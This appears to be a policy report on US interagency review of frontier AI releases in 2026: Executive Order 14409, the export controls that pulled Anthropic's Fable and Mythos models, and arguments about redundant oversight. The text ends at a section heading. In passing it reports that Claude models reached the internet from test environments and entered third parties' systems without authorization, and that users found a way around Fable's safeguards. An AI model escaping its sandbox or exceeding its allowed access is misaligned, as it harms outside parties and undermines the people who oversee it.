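# Interagency review and sign-off before frontier AI deployment

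## What interagency review is and who decides on AI releases

Interagency review is a procedure under which one government agency may act only after a second agency has answered a stated question about the action. Under American wildlife law, for example, a federal agency that plans to build a dam must first ask the federal wildlife agencies whether the dam is likely to jeopardize a protected species. The agency planning the dam is called the lead agency because it decides whether to build. The wildlife agency is the reviewing agency, and it answers only the question Congress assigned to it, not whether the country needs a dam.

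Such arrangements are common. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, finds overlapping authority in virtually every field of regulation, from border security to food safety. Administrative law scholars Freeman and Rossi (2012), who surveyed the tools for managing that overlap, note that Congress often requires an agency with sole authority over a problem to consult another agency before acting when the decision affects that other agency's mission.

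Interagency review became a serious option for artificial intelligence in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, gave select partners the first access so that they could strengthen their defenses against cyberattacks. Mythos is a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Officials and legislators have argued ever since about whether the government should examine such models before the public can use them. Part of that debate is whether the agency that decides should also need a second agency's opinion or approval.

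### Two settings

The question arises in two settings, and the source of legal authority differs between them.

In one, a government body wants to use an AI system itself. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, reports that he directed the national security agencies to work with industry to give their staff the most advanced frontier models, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. An agency that acts on the memorandum is both the decision-maker and the user. If the president wants a second agency to check it, Freeman and Rossi point out that he may demand consultation among executive branch agencies even where Congress has not, unless a statute forbids it.

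In the other setting, a government body clears or restricts a release by a private developer. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as a turning point. The president's instructions to his own agencies do not bind private developers. According to Just Security, an online journal of national security law, an administration could impose a mandatory permit only under an existing statute or a new one from Congress. On that view, the president could add a reviewing agency when Commerce uses its existing power over exports, but this would not create a general power to license releases.

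### How much weight the second agency's view carries

A reviewing agency's answer can bind the lead agency hardly at all or completely. Five degrees cover most of the range.

| Degree | What it means for the lead agency | If the reviewing agency objects |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | It must tell the reviewing agency what it plans | It may go ahead |
| Consultation | It must ask for the reviewing agency's view and consider it | It may go ahead, unless the statute provides otherwise |
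| Opinion | It must obtain a written answer to a stated question and respond to it | It may go ahead, but has to give its reasons |
| Concurrence | It must obtain the reviewing agency's agreement before it acts | It may not act |
| Veto | It decides, but the reviewing agency can stop or undo the decision | The decision falls |

These labels are only a starting point. Freeman and Rossi, who arrange federal statutes along a similar scale, warn that a provision's wording can mislead readers about whether it is procedural or substantive, and that what counts is how it works in practice. Their main example is the wildlife consultation described above. The agency with the dam formally keeps its discretion, but it risks penalties and a defeat in court if it disregards the answer, so the consultation can work as a veto. At the weak end of the scale, a statute under which an agency "may consult" another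 adds little, because officials could already do so.

A reviewing agency's power depends as much on timing as on the label given to its role. If the agency misses its deadline, a default rule may treat its silence as agreement, treat it as refusal, or extend the period. A concurrence requirement that treats silence as agreement after 30 days gives an agency strong power if it has enough staff to respond in time, and almost none if it doesn't.

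### Checks that involve no second agency

Much of the oversight of frontier models takes place outside interagency review. A developer tests its own models before release. It knows them better than anyone, but it also has a financial interest in releasing them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, builds on such testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: the company's internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board. None of these layers includes a government agency, and the commitments are voluntary.

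Audits by private firms can also be compulsory. Illinois lawmakers passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June 2026 discussion draft in Congress that would have required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to company records, personnel and systems. These auditors check whether a company follows its safety plan, but they have no part in the government's decision.

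Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat with a bill to promote, argues that private testers can help developers but cannot replace government review, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. His point about clearances is stronger than his point about capacity. Clearances matter for cyber capability, where the government's own benchmarks are classified, but capacity is a problem for agencies too. At the same event, he urged Congress to examine whether the main civilian cyber defense agency has enough people and money, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

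Review inside a single agency is the process most easily confused with interagency review. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 to make developers submit their most powerful models to a testing program in the Department of Energy. That would be a demanding government check, but every office taking part would answer to the same secretary. A reviewing agency, as this report uses the term, has its own head and statutory mission, so it can disagree with the lead agency and maintain its position.

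Having two agencies involved does not always amount to interagency review. Freeman and Rossi describe workplace safety law, where one agency writes and enforces the standards and a separate commission hears employers' disputes. Congress separated the two to keep the judging impartial, and the commission has no say until the first agency has acted.

### What deployment means for a frontier model

Developers usually deploy frontier models in stages, so a rule that applies "before deployment" has to specify which stage.

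The first is internal use, in which only the company's own staff run the model, often as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Internal use can still cause harm. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered third parties' systems without authorization after reaching the internet from test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The next stage is a limited preview, in which the developer opens the model to chosen outsiders. Anthropic did this with Mythos. OpenAI did it with GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, at the government's request, for a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. The stage after that is general release, in which ordinary customers can use the model through an app or a programming interface. The administration gave the go-ahead for GPT-5.6's general release in early July, according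 to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

Through all of these stages, the model normally stays on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and users send requests and receive the output. The June restriction on Fable and Mythos could take effect at once because whoever runs the servers can cut off access.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not one released with open weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. The developer can later delete the files from its own site, but copies already downloaded will keep working without its servers. People who have copies can share them or retrain them to remove the model's safeguards. A government can order the developer to stop distributing the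 weights, but it has no way to find all the copies, many of which are probably abroad. A reviewer who discovers a danger late can therefore still limit the damage from a hosted model, but only a review that ends before publication can keep an open-weight model out of circulation.

The rules and proposals of 2026 apply to different stages of a model's development and release. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, developers may volunteer a model for government examination for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, so the review comes before limited preview. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would also cover earlier stages. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development or internal use, as well as deployment, on finding an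 imminent catastrophic risk.

### The federal bodies involved

Seven federal bodies recur in the American debate.

- BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the Commerce Department's export control agency.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the AI testing body inside the Commerce Department.
- The NSA, the National Security Agency, is the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency and works on both cyberattack and cyber defense.
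- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sits in the Department of Homeland Security and helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure.
- The National Cyber Director is a White House official who advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates it across agencies.
- Energy, the Department of Energy, runs the national laboratories and looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile.
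- HHS, the Department of Health and Human Services, covers public health and, through the Food and Drug Administration, the approval of medicines.

CAISI and the NSA have only partly overlapping knowledge. CAISI's agreements with developers cover unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, while the NSA can test against classified material. The two also differ in legal standing. CAISI currently works with developers by agreement, and the June discussion draft would have established it in law.

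The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", those above a classified threshold of cyber capability. The section on frontier models also assigns roles to CISA, the National Cyber Director and Commerce. It does not name BIS, Energy or HHS, though it allows for "other agencies, as appropriate". Because the threshold measures only cyber capability, a model that is dangerous mainly for the information it could provide about pathogens might fall below it.

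### The legal position in December 2026

No US statute requires two agencies to approve the release of a private frontier model, and none generally requires even one agency's approval. The developer therefore has the legal power to decide when to release, subject to laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as export controls. Trump's order does not change this, because section 3(c) disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The Congressional Research Service lists federal requirements for pre-release testing among the options Congress might consider.

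Congress has considered several bills and passed none. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. The bill closest to interagency review is Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on November 10. The Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and the NSA would examine each covered model. If the government ran out of time, the developer could release the model. The bill is before two House committees. The FRONTIER Act was still being revised on December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

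The annual defense bill, the most likely route for a late change, was also unfinished at that date, and the AI additions under discussion concerned chip exports. The House's July version includes an AI incident reporting program, but only for the Defense Department's own systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Change could also come from the White House. On October 4, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Its recommendations are therefore due by early February 2027.

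Some critics consider the formal position a fiction. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls on Anthropic made every later government request to a developer an implicit threat, and that the result is licensing without a statute. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation makes much the same argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The timing partly supports them, since OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but narrowed it two weeks after the action against Anthropic. Outsiders cannot establish whether it did so out of fear or agreement.

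Even if the critics are right, their argument does not settle whether a release needs consent from one agency or several. The White House finalized its review framework in August and kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose results or even participation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was still asking which models the framework covers.

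### Two claims about a second agency

The case for interagency review is that a second agency catches what the first overlooks. Freeman and Rossi list better expertise and insurance against one agency's failure among the possible benefits of agencies sharing a field. In AI, for example, a tester without access to classified information may pass a model that the NSA would not, or a cyber agency may miss a biological risk.

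The argument against interagency review is that a second agency mostly adds time. The same two scholars list disputes over jurisdiction, duplicated work and, at the extreme, inaction among the drawbacks. Trump appears to share the concern about delay. He called off a first signing of the order because, CBS News reports, he did not want the government to slow innovation.

Both claims can be true of the same procedure, and argument alone cannot settle either. Deciding between them would require records from fields where agencies already review one another, showing how often the reviewing agency changed the decision, whether the change improved it, and how long everyone waited for it.

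## How the US government reviewed frontier models in 2026

In April 2026, the US government tested frontier models only when developers agreed. By the end of June, it had forced one company to take two models off the market, and a second company had narrowed a launch at its request. Treasury, Commerce, the NSA, CISA and several White House offices were each involved at some point. According to the administration, none of them needed another's formal agreement, so the year shows how agencies handle frontier models when no set procedure determines whom they must consult.

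### Testing by agreement in April and May

Anthropic itself made the first important release decision of the year. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that the company found Mythos could discover thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and limited the first preview to about 150 organizations involved in cyber defense. Anthropic called this release Project Glasswing.

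Government bodies wanted to use Mythos as well as review it. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that Anthropic worked to extend access across the government, but the rollout was at times rocky, even for a key cybersecurity agency. The Pentagon was in open conflict with the company. In March it had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on certain military uses of its models, and a federal judge had blocked parts of that designation.

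The Commerce Department took a more cooperative approach. On May 5, its testing body, CAISI, announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it access to their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024 and renegotiated them to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

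Under these agreements, CAISI tested models but could not hold back a release, which was the developer's decision. CAISI also had little protection against White House interference. In April, the administration pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic.

The day before CAISI's announcement, reports appeared that the administration was considering a mandatory review before release. That raised the question of whether CAISI or the NSA should run it. The order that followed in June gave the NSA the main technical judgment. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, later objected that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her objection is about accountability,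 which the NSA's technical skill doesn't address.

The length of the review was also in dispute. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May proposed 90 days. David Sacks, his AI adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 days because developers could now take part without delaying new models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the change to lobbying. The public argument was about release schedules and did not settle how long a thorough test takes.

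### What Section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of cyber capability and a voluntary framework for developers. The order specifies who must act and whom they must consult, and these lists differ by task.

| Task | Who acts | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified test and design the framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
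| Determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The Director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science and technology adviser, the Director of CISA, and other Pentagon officials as appropriate |
| Determine whether a given model meets the threshold | "The Federal Government" | Not stated |
| Examine a covered model for up to 30 days | "The Federal Government" | Not stated |
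| Select trusted partners for early access | The developer, together with "the Federal Government" | Not stated |

NIST, the part of Commerce that houses CAISI, has a say in designing the test but is not on the list for the threshold. CAISI, the government's most experienced tester of unreleased models, is therefore not assured a say when the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as covered. Breaking Defense describes the NSA as having to consult agencies from Commerce to Treasury, but the sentence on the threshold names neither department.

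The order entitles the officials on the lists to be consulted but gives them few other rights. It sets no deadline for their answers, does not require the answers to be in writing, and does not require the director to explain why he rejected one. CISA could object that a threshold was too high to protect hospitals and water systems, and the director could still adopt that threshold the same day.

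Read literally, the order also lets the director set the threshold but doesn't specify which part of the government applies it to individual models. Critics assume that the NSA does both. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote that a developer can decline to hand over a model but can't opt out of the NSA's classification.

The 30-day period comes before the release to "other trusted partners", but many reports wrongly place it before public release, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and S&P Global (2026).

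If a developer plans to give a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the order allows the government's period to begin on August 2, before any other outsider has the model. Under the common misreading, the period would begin on September 1, and the government would be testing the model alongside the partners it was supposed to help select.

The order does not require the examiners to reach a finding, allow them to withhold approval, or specify what they should do if a model alarms them. This is because Section 3(c) bars mandatory licensing, but the bar is narrow. It provides only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a license requirement, and Section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other laws. Commerce therefore kept all its export powers, and it used one of them ten days later.

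### The June 12 letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5, the safeguarded version of its Mythos-class model, to the public on June 9. Mythos 5, which lacks some of the cyber safeguards, went only to vetted organizations. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned date and that the government had not objected. If that is right, officials had a chance to examine the model and allowed the release without recording a view. No rule defined what their silence meant, so Anthropic could not treat it as clearance.

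On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was by one account responding to the administration's request for feedback. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reconstructs what followed from interviews with three officials who asked for anonymity. On Friday morning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide on a response. Over about 24 hours, officials held several tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pressing the company to withdraw the model voluntarily.

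The officials then decided to cut off access, and Trump signed off soon after, according to Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The administration blames Anthropic. A senior official quoted in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, complained of the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities. Another told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to ...", according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

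Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which was an is-informed letter. BIS, the export control agency, uses these letters to tell one company that a named export now needs a license. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It then needed a license to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

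The NSA, which was working with the latest version of Mythos, was among the users that lost access, Nextgov reports. The letter was aimed at foreigners, and the NSA lost the model only as a side effect. Ten days earlier, the president had made the NSA's director the government's judge of which cyber capabilities warranted special attention. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but withdrew the offer within days because of the letter.

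*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the decision. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation, tied to particular countries such as China and Russia, on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The firm calls it unprecedented to apply these grounds to every foreign person.

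Commerce also treated remote use of a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, BIS had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the letter exceeded the government's statutory authority.

In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, the Export Control Reform Act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. If it had not, they asked what authority it had acted under. They also asked which parts of the executive branch had helped prepare the technical evaluations, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance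 to fix the problem.

### How access came back

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 organizations regained access. Fable 5 remained unavailable until after June 30, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day.

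In between, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* adds that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic reported that finding and benefits from it, so it deserves some caution. If the company's account is correct, Commerce's own testers thought well of the safeguards, even though a weakness in them had prompted Commerce's emergency order. Both can be true, because strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's report, doubted that this one was serious. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had tried the technique on known flaws and on code with planted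 flaws, and had found no new danger in real-world code.

In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look proactively for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and confine Mythos 5 to approved US organizations. The Atlantic Council notes that BIS often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, whereas the two sides negotiated these terms in private. Other developers cannot tell from the terms what would keep their own models available. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* adds that the settlement covered only these two models, so Commerce could impose similar controls on the next one.

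### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, gave the clearest official account of the process at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing on July 14. According to S&P Global, he said that the June letter had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required.

Kessler based this on the difference between two procedures. The State, Defense and Energy departments review a company's application for an export license, but an is-informed letter needs no formal sign-off from them. For such letters, he said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a license. Commerce can therefore stop all foreign access to a product without asking the three departments that can review its decision to allow a single shipment.

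Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked what the decision was based on. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Jayapal then asked whether BIS had done that analysis. Kessler replied that another part of Commerce handles assessments, and named CAISI. He added that the US government makes its own independent assessments of frontier models.

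This answer establishes that CAISI is the office that assesses models, but not that CAISI had assessed Amazon's claim before Lutnick signed. Even if it had, the check would have stayed inside one department, with the tester and the decision-maker answering to the same secretary. The distinction between letters and licenses also does not address the House members' question, which was about the statute on emerging technologies, not the routine for license applications.

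Members of both parties criticized the agency's approach. Jayapal called the enforcement ad hoc. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases.

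Ami Bera, a California Democrat, doubted that the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that developers who do not follow the process in the June order know what to expect, because his agency has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of their models.

### The preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 went more smoothly. The company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch. At the government's request, it began with a limited preview of the three GPT-5.6 models on June 26, the day of the first concession to Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news". According to Nextgov, the company described the preview as a short-term step and said it did not want government access reviews to become the long-term default. General release followed on July 9.

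In its announcement, OpenAI referred only to "the U.S. government" and did not name the agency that made the request, the test that the models had to pass or the official who could end the preview. The request also fell outside the procedure in the June order. The framework did not yet exist, and the order provided for a government examination before partners received a model, whereas here the partner stage was the waiting period. It remains unknown whether testers found any dangers or asked for any changes in those 13 days.

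By August 3, five Democratic senators were still trying to find out who made these decisions. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked six officials, including Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, to name the agencies and officials who evaluate models and decide on restrictions. It also asked them to explain the role of each, including CAISI, the NSA and the National Security Council, and inquired about notice, deadlines and appeals for affected companies.

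The senators argued that unpredictability itself harms security, because customers who cannot count on American models may turn to Chinese ones. As evidence, they pointed out that the share price of a Chinese AI lab on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June 12 action. A share price reflects investors' expectations at best, and the senators offered no figures on customers who had switched.

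### The framework that nobody may read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had read the framework or when companies would start using it. On August 4, officials discussed the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others.

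Public information about the framework comes from people familiar with those discussions. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either term. Developers submit a model close to its launch-ready form. The government then holds it in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees may face limits on using it. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, even though no government can recall them once they are published.

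A mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, runs the review. This could provide several kinds of expertise, but it differs from interagency review, in which a lead agency consults a reviewing agency and each has a defined question and an answer to defend. With a mixed panel, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA objected and was overruled, or whether anyone consulted CISA. The NSA does appear to be a central member. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in late August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" models, but did not disclose which companies were taking part.

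The secrecy drew complaints from across the political spectrum. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only companies know its contents. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer models that appeared to have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from left and right asked the government in September to publish the rulebook. There is good reason to classify the test itself, since a list of the attacks a model can carry out would help attackers, but that reason does not apply to the names of the participating agencies or the order in which they act.

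### Changes from October to December

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on October 4, brought more agencies into the discussion without giving any of them a formal role in release decisions. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's Under Secretary for research and engineering, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Michael called Amodei "a liar" on social media, as Rasser (2026) recalls in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

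The Force has concentrated on what happens after an incident. Its charter reportedly includes considering whether developers should be legally required to report breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards to the government. At its first meeting, it set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, while a presidential science council took on a study of risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

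On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published joint guidance on handling incidents in which an AI agent takes harmful actions that nobody told it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices, including a risk assessment before a developer starts a training run, an evaluation or a deployment. Under the guidance, the developer's own leadership, rather than the agencies, decides whether the risk is acceptable.

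CAISI grew weaker over the same months. It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some observers think this could bring the center more money and attention. It also makes the center less useful as a check, because it is harder for the center to contradict White House decisions while reporting to the White House.

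On December 3, the Force met the companies that had signed the White House accord in September. They agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These steps strengthen private checks but leave the government's own procedure as it was in August.

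### Is it licensing?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, and the Center for American Progress both describe the government's role as a "de facto licensing regime". In response, the White House can point to the text of its order, under which developers choose whether to submit a model and when to release it, and officials get at most 30 days with it. Clayton likewise told an interviewer in October that the government should be informed at each step but should not hold developers back.

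Kessler's reply to Bera is the critics' best evidence, because he controls the export tools and presented their use as the consequence of leaving a path that the order calls voluntary. Michael made a similar argument in October, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). A developer that hears this from Commerce and the Pentagon has good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

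Still, the arrangement fell short of licensing. A licensing statute normally names the agency that decides, the grounds for refusal, a deadline and a route of appeal. Developers in 2026 had none of these. Unlike license applicants, they could legally release a model without permission, but getting permission gave them no protection. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process under a statute.

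### What a consultation on June 12 might have changed

Suppose Commerce had been required to show the draft letter to the NSA, CISA and the State Department before Lutnick signed it, and each had 24 hours to reply in writing. The effect on the NSA would have been the easiest to catch, because the agency was using Mythos and would surely have said so. CISA could have listed the infrastructure operators that relied on the model to find flaws in their systems, and State could have warned about the European Union.

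Those answers might well have produced a narrower letter. The June 26 exemption covered trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and nothing suggests that officials needed two weeks to learn about those partners. If the first letter had included the exemption, about 100 organizations could have kept access to Mythos 5 throughout.

It is much harder to guess whether the NSA would have found Fable dangerous. It might have agreed with Anthropic that other models could already do what Amazon's researchers had shown, a view that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported in an open letter. It might equally have known of something worse and strengthened the case for a shutdown. Either way, Congress could have asked for a document, whereas now it has Kessler's assurance that an assessment took place.

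A second agency would probably have missed the most damaging fact, that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, because only the company knew it. A requirement to hear from the company would have revealed it, provided that officials showed the company the draft. Consulting other agencies would also have done little if the president had already decided, since the heads of all three agencies serve under him.

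The delay caused by a duty to consult depends on how much time the duty allows. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic, and the agencies could have prepared their answers in that time with almost no added delay. A 30-day review would have been absurd, because Fable would have stayed online for the whole episode, which lasted 18 days. If the officials' fears were right, even one extra day would have given attackers time to search for flaws. An emergency rule could let Commerce act at once and require the consultation within, say, three days. The NSA would still have lost Mythos that evening, but someone would have had to explain the following week why the agency still didn't have it.

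A duty to answer would have been more useful before the launch on June 9. Anthropic had told the government what it planned to release and when. Amazon reported the bypass two days after the launch, so government testers with a few weeks and a clear question might have found it before the public depended on the model. But the rule would have delayed Fable and every other model it covered, including those in which the testers found nothing.

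## When a second reviewer prevents errors and when it only adds delay

Engineers build backup parts into a machine so that it keeps working when one part fails. In 1969, the political scientist Martin Landau applied this idea to government, disputing the common view that any overlap between agencies is waste. His article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, opens with a flight that had rudder trouble. The pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

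Landau also thought that redundancy helps an organization notice its mistakes. He wrote that if an organization had only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). An agency that has misjudged an AI model often cannot tell, because the evidence that persuaded it still looks persuasive, so someone with different evidence has to check its judgment.

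A second reviewer is only partly comparable to a spare part. A backup pump adds weight and expense but rarely keeps a sound aircraft on the ground, whereas a reviewing agency can block a safe release or delay it for months. Its value therefore depends on whether it prevents more harm than its mistakes and delays cause.

### What a reviewing agency can catch

The simplest benefit of a second reviewer is knowledge the lead agency lacks. Freeman and Rossi argue that a duty to consult can make officials consider information they would otherwise miss, would rather ignore or could not have produced themselves. Scientists at HHS could add that kind of knowledge to an NSA review, whereas a second team of cyber specialists with the same tools would mostly repeat the NSA's work.

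Agencies also favor their own missions. Officials who want to use a model have a reason to find it safe, and colleagues who share that goal can make one another more confident that it is. Freeman and Rossi suggest that people with a different mission can challenge such a closed culture. But the reviewing agency is biased too. If Congress blames a security agency for every attack but never for blocking a useful product, the agency's officials will probably object too often.

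Merging the two agencies would not remove the conflict. Biber (2012), in a reply to Freeman and Rossi, treats the choice between combining decisions in one agency and splitting them among several as a permanent problem of government. After the September 11 attacks, Congress combined dozens of agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Freeman and Rossi report that disputes over drug investigations persisted and that federal auditors warned the arrangements could endanger officers. A merger can also move a disagreement inside one agency, where Congress is less likely to hear of it.

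A third reason to add a second agency is that the regulated firm may pressure the first. A developer that needs two approvals has to win over two sets of officials, and one agency may refuse even if the other gives in. Freeman and Rossi give the example of an offshore oil rig, where a Coast Guard inspection might still find a safety violation if the energy regulator failed to enforce its standards.

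A second reviewer offers less protection when a firm can choose which agency to approach. In some accounts of the 2008 financial crisis, banks went to sympathetic regulators to counter a tougher one. Competitors can also exploit the process if either agency can veto a release, because a rival that wants a model held back needs to persuade only one agency, while the developer must persuade both.

### What a reviewing agency can cost

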